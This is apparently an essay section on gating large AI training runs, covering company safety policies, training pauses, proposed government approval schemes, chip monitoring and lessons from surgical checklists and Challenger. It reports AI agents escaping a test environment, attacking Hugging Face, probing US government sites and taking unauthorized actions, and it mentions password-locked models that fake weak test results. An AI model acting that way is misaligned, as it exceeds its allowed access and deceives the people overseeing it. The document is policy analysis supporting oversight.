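Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best-known attempt to bind a developer during training. It required tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold, and at least every three months. It divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company had to meet the standard for each level before its models reached that level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

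Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. With a test at every fourfold rise, a model that had just passed would be tested again before it could reach that level. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality work. The delay was short and the explanation reasonable, but a company that writes its own rules can relax any that it finds hard to meet.

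In October 2024, Anthropic's policy still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards," according to the company's change log. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also schedules its regular risk reports by date rather than after a set increase in compute.

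Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development, one for when it is ahead and one for when its competitors are well protected, cover only "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic plans other safeguards for such models.

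The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead also ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic halts the example run on day 29 because its safeguards are inadequate, and a competitor catches up on day 40. Anthropic could then resume even if its safeguards were no better, unless all its competitors with such models had strong protections. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

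### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead." Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic feared that one developer would pause while others pressed on without strong safeguards. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the promise before learning how keeping it would affect the company.

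Critics care most about the purpose of the promise. People in the debate often compare the company to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself in this way. One critic there recalls that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them, and that they presented it as an explicit commitment, in contrast to vaguer promises not to advance AI capabilities.

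In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks press accounts of a company walking back its core safety promise are oversimplified but don't seem wrong. He reports that some outsiders now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. GovAI is more sympathetic. It would rather the company be honest about its constraints than keep a commitment it would not have followed, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

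The episode is discouraging for a launch gate, even if GovAI is right that a false promise is worse than none. The promise to pause was written in advance, as a stop rule should be, but it lasted only until the company expected to lose a lot by keeping it. A stop rule for a single run is easier to keep, since it has to last two months instead of several years. It would be stronger if changing it required the consent of someone outside management.

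### What other companies promise

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, which create a new kind of threat. At the lower High level, it requires appropriate security during development and further safeguards before release. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

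Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are similar thresholds, and METR counted both companies' policies among the eight with conditions for halting development. Of the policies METR quotes, Meta's has the bluntest wording. It states that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

All these promises depend on the developer noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. If nobody tests the model between day 0 and day 58, the developer can complete the example run without breaking any of them.

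### Runs that companies have stopped or delayed

Until 2026, the promises were nearly all there was to go on. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly announced several pauses.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Tighter, tested research environments |
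| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Manual review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfaction with safety progress |

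OpenAI's summer pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, so at least some of the company's chips were still in use.

OpenAI was also worried about Astra's hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work on the model after saying that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Of these cases, this comes closest to a written threshold taking effect during development. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, as a stop rule should require when the evidence is unclear.

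Anthropic's summer pause came after unauthorized actions by its own agents. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company halted only the riskier training environments and used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, a more specific condition than most of those in the table.

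OpenAI's second halt illustrates the risk of restarting too soon. The company had tightened its safeguards over the summer, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these proved insufficient and that agents got out of a secure test environment again in September. The company had also found that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and expected to pause again. Since OpenAI had presumably been confident in August too, it would have been better to have people who hadn't designed the new safeguards test them by repeating the attack that had succeeded.

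Only Anthropic's November decision resembles a launch gate. The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) says the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

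Six weeks of idle chips would cost about $250 million on the example's cluster, but a company that postpones a run can give the chips other jobs. Amodei was more concerned about competitors. He called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Other news may have caused the rise, but it hardly suggests that a safety delay must ruin a company's share price.

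Amodei also announced a hold point for the end of training. After training each model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lotz describes the wait as experimental. Unlike most of the conditions for restarting, it is easy to check because it lasts a fixed number of days.

No developer appears to have publicly halted a pretraining run partway through for safety reasons. OpenAI's September pause is a possible exception, because news reports don't specify what kind of training was paused. The other halts affected reinforcement learning and came after agents had visibly misbehaved. No company has yet shown publicly that a worrying test result is enough to make it stop a half-finished pretraining run that is otherwise going well.

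Anthropic's delay leaves its executives with a similar decision. Ortutay reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. By then the chips will be available, competitors may have moved ahead, and the people judging whether progress is satisfactory will be the ones who want to start the run.

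## Approval by governments

A company that pauses its own work can also decide when to resume. If the law required a government to approve each large run, the company would have to persuade someone outside the company. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such approval today, though EU law does require companies to give notice. Several people have proposed requiring approval, and one of them has worked out most of the procedure.

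### A scheme borrowed from aircraft

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 proposal, adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify a new type of airplane. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, although another agency could do the job.

A developer would first tell the agency how much compute it planned to use, counting both pretraining and later training. Normally only plans above 10^26 FLOP would need further review, but the agency could also review a slightly smaller run or one with an unusual design. The agency would then appoint a certification board of independent machine learning experts and its own inspectors and officials, plus any consultants the board wanted. The board would decide how involved to be, and an experienced developer repeating a familiar design could expect less scrutiny than a newcomer trying a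 new one.

The developer would then submit a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts.

| Part | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Model details | The design, the training data and the planned form of release |
| Training timeline | The exact FLOP for pretraining, reinforcement learning and any other stage |
| Checkpoint estimates | Predicted test scores at points during the run, with tolerance ranges and supporting arguments |
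| Safety measures | Frequent tests, and safeguards that could handle abilities somewhat beyond the forecast |
| Site and security | Data centers that can resist the thieves the model is likely to attract |

The board would examine the checkpoint estimates most closely, and would probably refuse an application if it could not confirm that the reasoning behind them was sound. Salvador expects developers to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's abilities means paying for unnecessary safeguards and underestimating them risks a pause later. A successful applicant receives a Training Authorization that fixes the design, timetable, compute budget and data centers, and can start training after notifying the agency.

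During the run, inspectors check that the safeguards are in use and that the training matches the authorization. The developer tests each checkpoint. If the scores fall outside the predicted range, it has to revise its estimates for the rest of training, and if the new estimates are much higher, it has to strengthen security. In extreme cases, the board can pause the run. Salvador's example is a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to get much better. In the 58-day run, that would be day 19, with $127 million spent. The board can also pause a run if it would probably have refused the application had it seen the new estimates. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer write the requirements for release, which saves time at the end.

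The monitoring would be loosest for very novel designs, which need it most. Salvador would accept wide tolerance ranges for them because nobody can forecast them well. The board would also depend on tests that the developer runs. Salvador concedes that the first version of such a law might cover only release, with approval for training added once models become more attractive to thieves.

### What could go wrong

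Salvador lists 13 difficulties with the scheme. He calls a difficulty shallow if it looks solvable, deep if it needs much more work before approval could succeed, and blurry if nobody can yet tell which it is.

| Grade | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Shallow | Training a large model in secret; regulating an industry with many firms; unfair burdens on small or new firms |
| Blurry | Faked test results; neglect of required safeguards; estimating the size and likelihood of risks; hiring enough talent |
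| Deep | Unapproved use of a model, for instance inside the company; listing every requirement for safety; proving that a model meets each one; a compute threshold that loses its meaning; harm to American leadership in AI |

He does not grade the thirteenth, which is that some other kind of regulation might work better.

Nobody knows how to write a rule against a model deceiving its operators that is as precise as an aviation safety rule, or which tests would prove that a model complied. For example, FAA rules require a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, which a test pilot can measure.

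Companies in other industries have faked test results. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. An AI developer could similarly fake results with a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker model until someone enters a password. Salvador proposes that the agency repeat a secret sample of the tests, but he still considers the problem blurry.

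His confidence that nobody could train a large model in secret is less justified now. It relied partly on a 2023 executive order, no longer in force, that required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity to the US government.

### Licensing and advance notice

Salvador was building on an older idea. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered requiring licenses for the release "and potentially the development" of the most capable models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper gives three reasons for regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. The first and third are reasons to act before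 release. But the paper's minimum standards mostly concern release, and it lists risk assessment before training among practices that still need development.

A lighter requirement than approval is for companies to inform governments before a training run. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including, "as appropriate, before and during training." In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists what they could tell governments in advance, including the dates of the run, its compute and data, the location and security of the cluster, the model's expected abilities, and who will test it and for how long.

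A government could check these items against one another. For example, if a developer reported that it would use 100,000 chips for 58 days but only 5×10^25 FLOP, the chips would be running at about 10 percent of their maximum speed. 40 percent is more usual, so an official would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. Advance notice also gives government testers time to prepare and lets security agencies help protect the cluster.

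Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could introduce approval in stages. They would first require notice of each run, then a safety case, and eventually permission, which they already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. A company that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. The earlier stages would give officials some practice before they had to make a binding decision. Belfield admits that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed.

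### What the law requires before training

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of any training they planned above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report how they would protect the training from sophisticated attackers, but they did not have to wait for a reply before starting. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

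California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training any model that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million, so it would have applied to the 58-day run. Developers would have needed protections against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety plan. Much of the checklist given earlier would therefore have been legally required in California. But no official would have had to approve the plan, and the state would have enforced the requirements in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

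The state laws that followed mainly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish a general safety framework and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company should therefore already have a framework when it starts its next run, but the law requires nothing specific to that run. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days.

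The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the start of a training run. A company that plans to offer a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training the model will take more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidance tells companies to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins. The example run would pass the threshold on day 3, and its developer would know this long before day 0, so the notice should normally arrive before the run starts, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to start it.

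Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hid a run would therefore face a substantial penalty. The Commission's power to stop a run is much less clear, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers read that exemption broadly. A company that never sold the model in Europe could avoid the notice duty.

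### The 2026 bills in Congress

The White House Accord is voluntary, and most American proposals in 2026 deal with models that already exist. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft could therefore remove the California and New York duties without replacing them with any check on training.

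The main exception is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The pause would stop large training runs from starting, at least for a time.

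Reports differ on what would happen after that. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that they would need a permit to work on advanced AI at all, and that the regulator could redefine "advanced" as the technology changes. Only the second version would require approval before a training run starts. Both accounts mention prison sentences of up to 20 years.

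The bill's sponsors introduced it in a Republican Congress, where it had little chance of passing. Democrats gained ground in the November elections, but Wilkins thinks the party's moderates may not support it, and Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight.

### Amodei's two proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, changed his position on government approval considerably between June and November 2026. In June, he wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments and Trump's AI order to require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares his plan to aircraft regulation and contrasts it with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the outside evaluator could not block a release.

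*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. If an independent evaluation was missing or inadequate, or found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models or restrict the ones already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations and not on its own view of the risk.

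Hardly any of this concerns the start of training. Developers would have to secure their training systems, and their six-monthly risk reports would cover any much riskier models they use internally. But a company banned from new deployments could still begin the 58-day training run the next day.

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for legislation, two of which apply to training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Companies would have to assess the risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model. The government could also block a company's training if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions.

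A power to block training runs, as in Amodei's scheme, is weaker than Salvador's requirement for board approval because a run can go ahead if the government does nothing. If the agency has too few experts, requiring approval delays safe runs, while relying on a power to block lets dangerous ones through. US drug law has used both systems. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the government had not objected within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress began requiring explicit approval, and companies still need it today.

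Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. This rule would delay internal use without requiring approval. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, under the plan, obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits either.

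### The AI Futures Project's reply

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, agrees that governments should be able to block training. He expects disputed judgments and many huge problems because risk assessment is so immature, but thinks giving governments this power would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He mainly disagrees about how much time such measures would gain.

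The group's model estimates how much various waiting periods would delay the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research. Waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay it by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic is doing, would delay it by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The estimates suggest that requiring approval before training runs would do little to slow the whole field, so its value would have to come from reviewers finding faults and missing safeguards.

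Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had proposed four domestic measures in August, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their best models, for instance by using all their chips to serve customers |
| Division of compute | At least 70 percent goes to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that companies publish |
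| Older models for research | Companies can automate AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors check that each company stays below a maximum, such as a 1 percent monthly risk of existential catastrophe |

They would choose the second option or the third, not both. The second would limit training without requiring anyone to approve a run. A company with a million chips could use only 50,000 of them for anything other than serving customers and published safety work. The 58-day run would take 116 days on those 50,000 chips, even if the company used them for nothing else. Auditors would only have to check how the company used its chips, which is much easier than judging whether a future model will be safe.

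The fourth measure resembles a launch gate, and the group considers it the best in principle because a company with strong evidence of safety could proceed. But it would give officials the most room for error or abuse, because risk assessments are subjective. The choice of risk limit would also be contentious, since even a 1 percent risk every month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

### International limits

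Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. One candidate is the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody could get approval for the 58-day run under that agreement, because the run's compute is 200 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The draft would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen chips running at 40 percent of full speed need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require monitoring of training, and nearly five years to reach the amount it bans. Someone hiding a cluster of that size could therefore do little with today's methods. Better methods would let them do more, so the draft also restricts research into them. This restriction is severe and probably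 the hardest to enforce, because a few people can do such research on modest equipment.

Belfield suggests an arrangement that would still allow large runs. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's system of regulation, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. He thinks this is practical because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

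### Finding a run that nobody approved

To catch unapproved runs, a government has to start by tracking chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique ID and listing it in a registry. Sellers would record every change of owner, and auditors would make random visits to check the chips' recorded locations. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to identify their largest customers. Salvador notes that this would help expose a developer that split a model's training between two suppliers.

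A government can know where AI chips are without knowing what they are used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could later retrieve. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced the snapshots. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential.

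Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If an unapproved run uses a fraction *f* of all the registered chips, and inspectors sample *s* of them, the chance that they miss it is

$$(1-f)^{s}$$

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and 100,000 of them are training a secret model. Inspectors who checked a random sample of 44 chips would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of those 100,000. If training became 36 times more efficient, which would take two years at the rate given earlier, the secret run would need only about 2,800 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 1,660 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling that many is still manageable, but the calculation assumes every chip is registered and nobody has tampered with its software.

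Timing is a bigger problem for requiring approval before launch. If inspectors came every three months, a developer could finish the 58-day run between two visits. With monthly visits, inspectors might not discover the run until the developer had spent about half the money. Belfield describes a faster check that could alert auditors within days. Auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but the check doesn't reveal what it is computing.

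The data centers needed for the largest runs are also hard to hide. Belfield points out that satellite images can often show a data center's power supply, such as gas turbines on the site. But the images don't show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies already own huge clusters for legitimate reasons, so the most likely violation is an unapproved run on a known cluster. Employees might be the best source of information about such runs, and Salvador wants stronger legal protection for those who report them.

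### Cost, secrecy and foreign competition

Belfield replies to the complaint about paperwork by observing that companies already have the information he wants. Anyone about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run knows when and where it will take place. This is convincing for notice but less so for approval, where the main cost is waiting. If the board took 30 days and the chips stood idle, the delay would cost $198 million, more than half the price of the example run. The law would therefore need to give the board a deadline, and companies would need to apply early. (US drug law gave regulators up to 180 days from 1962, three times as long as the whole run.)

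An application would also contain the company's most valuable secrets. Salvador notes that the FAA receives detailed aircraft designs and that these are not regularly stolen. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a stolen aircraft design is little use without a factory, whereas a rival with enough chips could use a stolen training method at once. Belfield would publish only general statements and give the details to governments, and he expects this to avoid problems with competition law as well. Officials could also reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company's offices, without keeping copies.

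Salvador rates foreign competition as a deep difficulty. If American companies had to wait for approval and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose the lead that approval was partly meant to protect. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also supports three bills on advanced chips as another way to hold China back.

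This objection is stronger the longer the delay. A month's review, done mostly while the company was still preparing, would use up little of even a short lead. Refusing runs for years could use up the whole lead, because a determined competitor would not be held back indefinitely by having only weaker models to copy or by tighter chip controls. A government that expected to refuse many runs would need to reach an agreement with China or accept losing the lead.

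## How well launch reviews have worked, and where the reactor comparison fails

Company and government approval schemes all assume that making people check and sign before a dangerous activity prevents harm. Researchers have tested that idea most thoroughly in surgery, because hospitals perform enough operations to compare death rates before and after introducing a checklist. Spaceflight and nuclear power have had far fewer disasters, but investigators have recorded in detail how the reviews before those disasters went wrong.

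### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that antibiotics were given on time, and introduce themselves by name.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from a large medical center in Seattle to a rural hospital in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

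Some of the improvement has an obvious cause. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. Its staff already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of patients, and that figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. Better teamwork may be the reason. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues could not rule this out, though having an observer in the operating room did not account for the results.

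A much larger test came from Ontario, which in 2010 began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, half done before each hospital adopted a checklist and half after. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

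The checklist may still have modestly reduced deaths in Ontario. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, which rules out a halving of deaths. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in the three months studied.

### Why the results differ

The two sides debated the difference in a 2019 joint article by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* It covers several places that introduced the checklist in different ways. Urbach and Dimick blame selection bias, because the most impressive results come from hospitals or teams that chose to take the checklist seriously and probably differed in other ways too. Haynes and his colleague Atul Gawande reply that Ontario imposed the checklist without enough support and that the study measured its effects too soon.

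| Place | How hospitals introduced the checklist | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Local leaders, training and visits from the researchers | Down by nearly half |
| Ontario | Compulsory public reporting, with no required team training | Down 8 percent, possibly by chance |
| South Carolina | Voluntary program with coaching and team training | Down 22 percent in hospitals that finished it, no overall effect in the state |
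| Scotland | Compulsory, within a supported national safety program | Down 39 percent |

Urbach and colleagues report that after a Dutch hospital adopted the checklist, the odds of death were 77 percent lower than before for patients whose teams completed every item, but 57 percent higher for patients whose teams did not use it at all. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Teams probably skip it most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, so comparing patients by checklist use can be very misleading.

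Selection is a weaker explanation for Scotland's results, because the program was national and patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. But the checklist was only one part of that program. The one randomized trial that Urbach and Dimick cite, which was run in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths.

González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three analyses that pooled earlier studies of the surgical checklist. In all three, the checklist was associated with about a quarter fewer deaths, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and he rated confidence in the pooled results "critically low." A modest benefit seems likely, but nobody has measured it well.

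Much of the disagreement may come from counting a check as done whenever its form was filled in. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) describes 294 operations that researchers watched in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the first cut 87 percent of the time and the final check only 9 percent of the time. When they attempted the check before the first cut, they covered all the required information in only 55 percent of cases.

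Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using video of 212 procedures on blood vessels at a Belgian hospital, in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*. Teams reported completing 95.5 percent of checklist items, but the video showed they had completed 46.8 percent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the check at all. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) stress surgeons' influence on everyone else in the room.

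At the same rates, a developer using the 16-item launch checklist would mark 15 items as done but actually do only seven or eight. Developers have some advantages over surgeons. They start large runs only a few times a year, so the check is less likely to become a habit, and they have weeks to do it instead of a minute or two. But the Ontario experience is a good reason to distrust a high reported completion rate and to ask for direct evidence, such as a recording of the halt drill. Having the chief executive attend the drill would also help.

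Nobody will be able to test a launch gate the way researchers tested the surgical checklist, because there will be too few large training runs. The 2009 checklist study compared 7,688 patients. If developers started 20 large runs a year in total, reaching that number of runs would take 384 years. Evidence about whether a gate works will have to come from the faults reviewers find and the incidents they miss.

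### How NASA approved Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before.

NASA had a thorough formal procedure for reviewing Shuttle launches. Contractors certified their own parts in writing, and the certificates passed up through several levels of management to a conference about two weeks before launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA followed this procedure for Challenger's last flight. But the review file for that flight, which was several inches thick, contained nothing about the O-ring problem.

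NASA had classed the booster joint that failed on Challenger since 1982 as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a backup seal eroded on a flight, the manager of the booster project placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. A launch gate for training runs could fail in the same way if the head of computing could waive the monitoring requirement and still mark it as met. The person who signs last should therefore receive every waiver, along with the number of earlier waivers for the same fault.

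On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. The shuttle project manager at the NASA center responsible for the boosters had decided not to raise the dispute with the next level of NASA management.

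The engineers did not have conclusive evidence. Hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, and when NASA asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The decision therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." A launch gate needs a written rule that nothing starts while the evidence is unclear. Otherwise people under pressure can reverse the burden of proof without noticing, as Lund said he did.

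Cautious wording obscured another contractor's objection. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. One of its executives testified that he told NASA the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Another assumed NASA understood this to mean that Rockwell did not support the launch, but NASA went ahead. Asking each signer for a plain yes or no would have removed the ambiguity.

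The same organization had postponed the launch a day earlier because of high crosswinds, for which it had written limits. On the morning of the launch, a team inspecting the ice measured about 8°F near the rear of the right booster, where the joint that later failed was. They did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. This is a good argument for numerical stop rules, but it also suggests that reviewers may overlook anything without a number.

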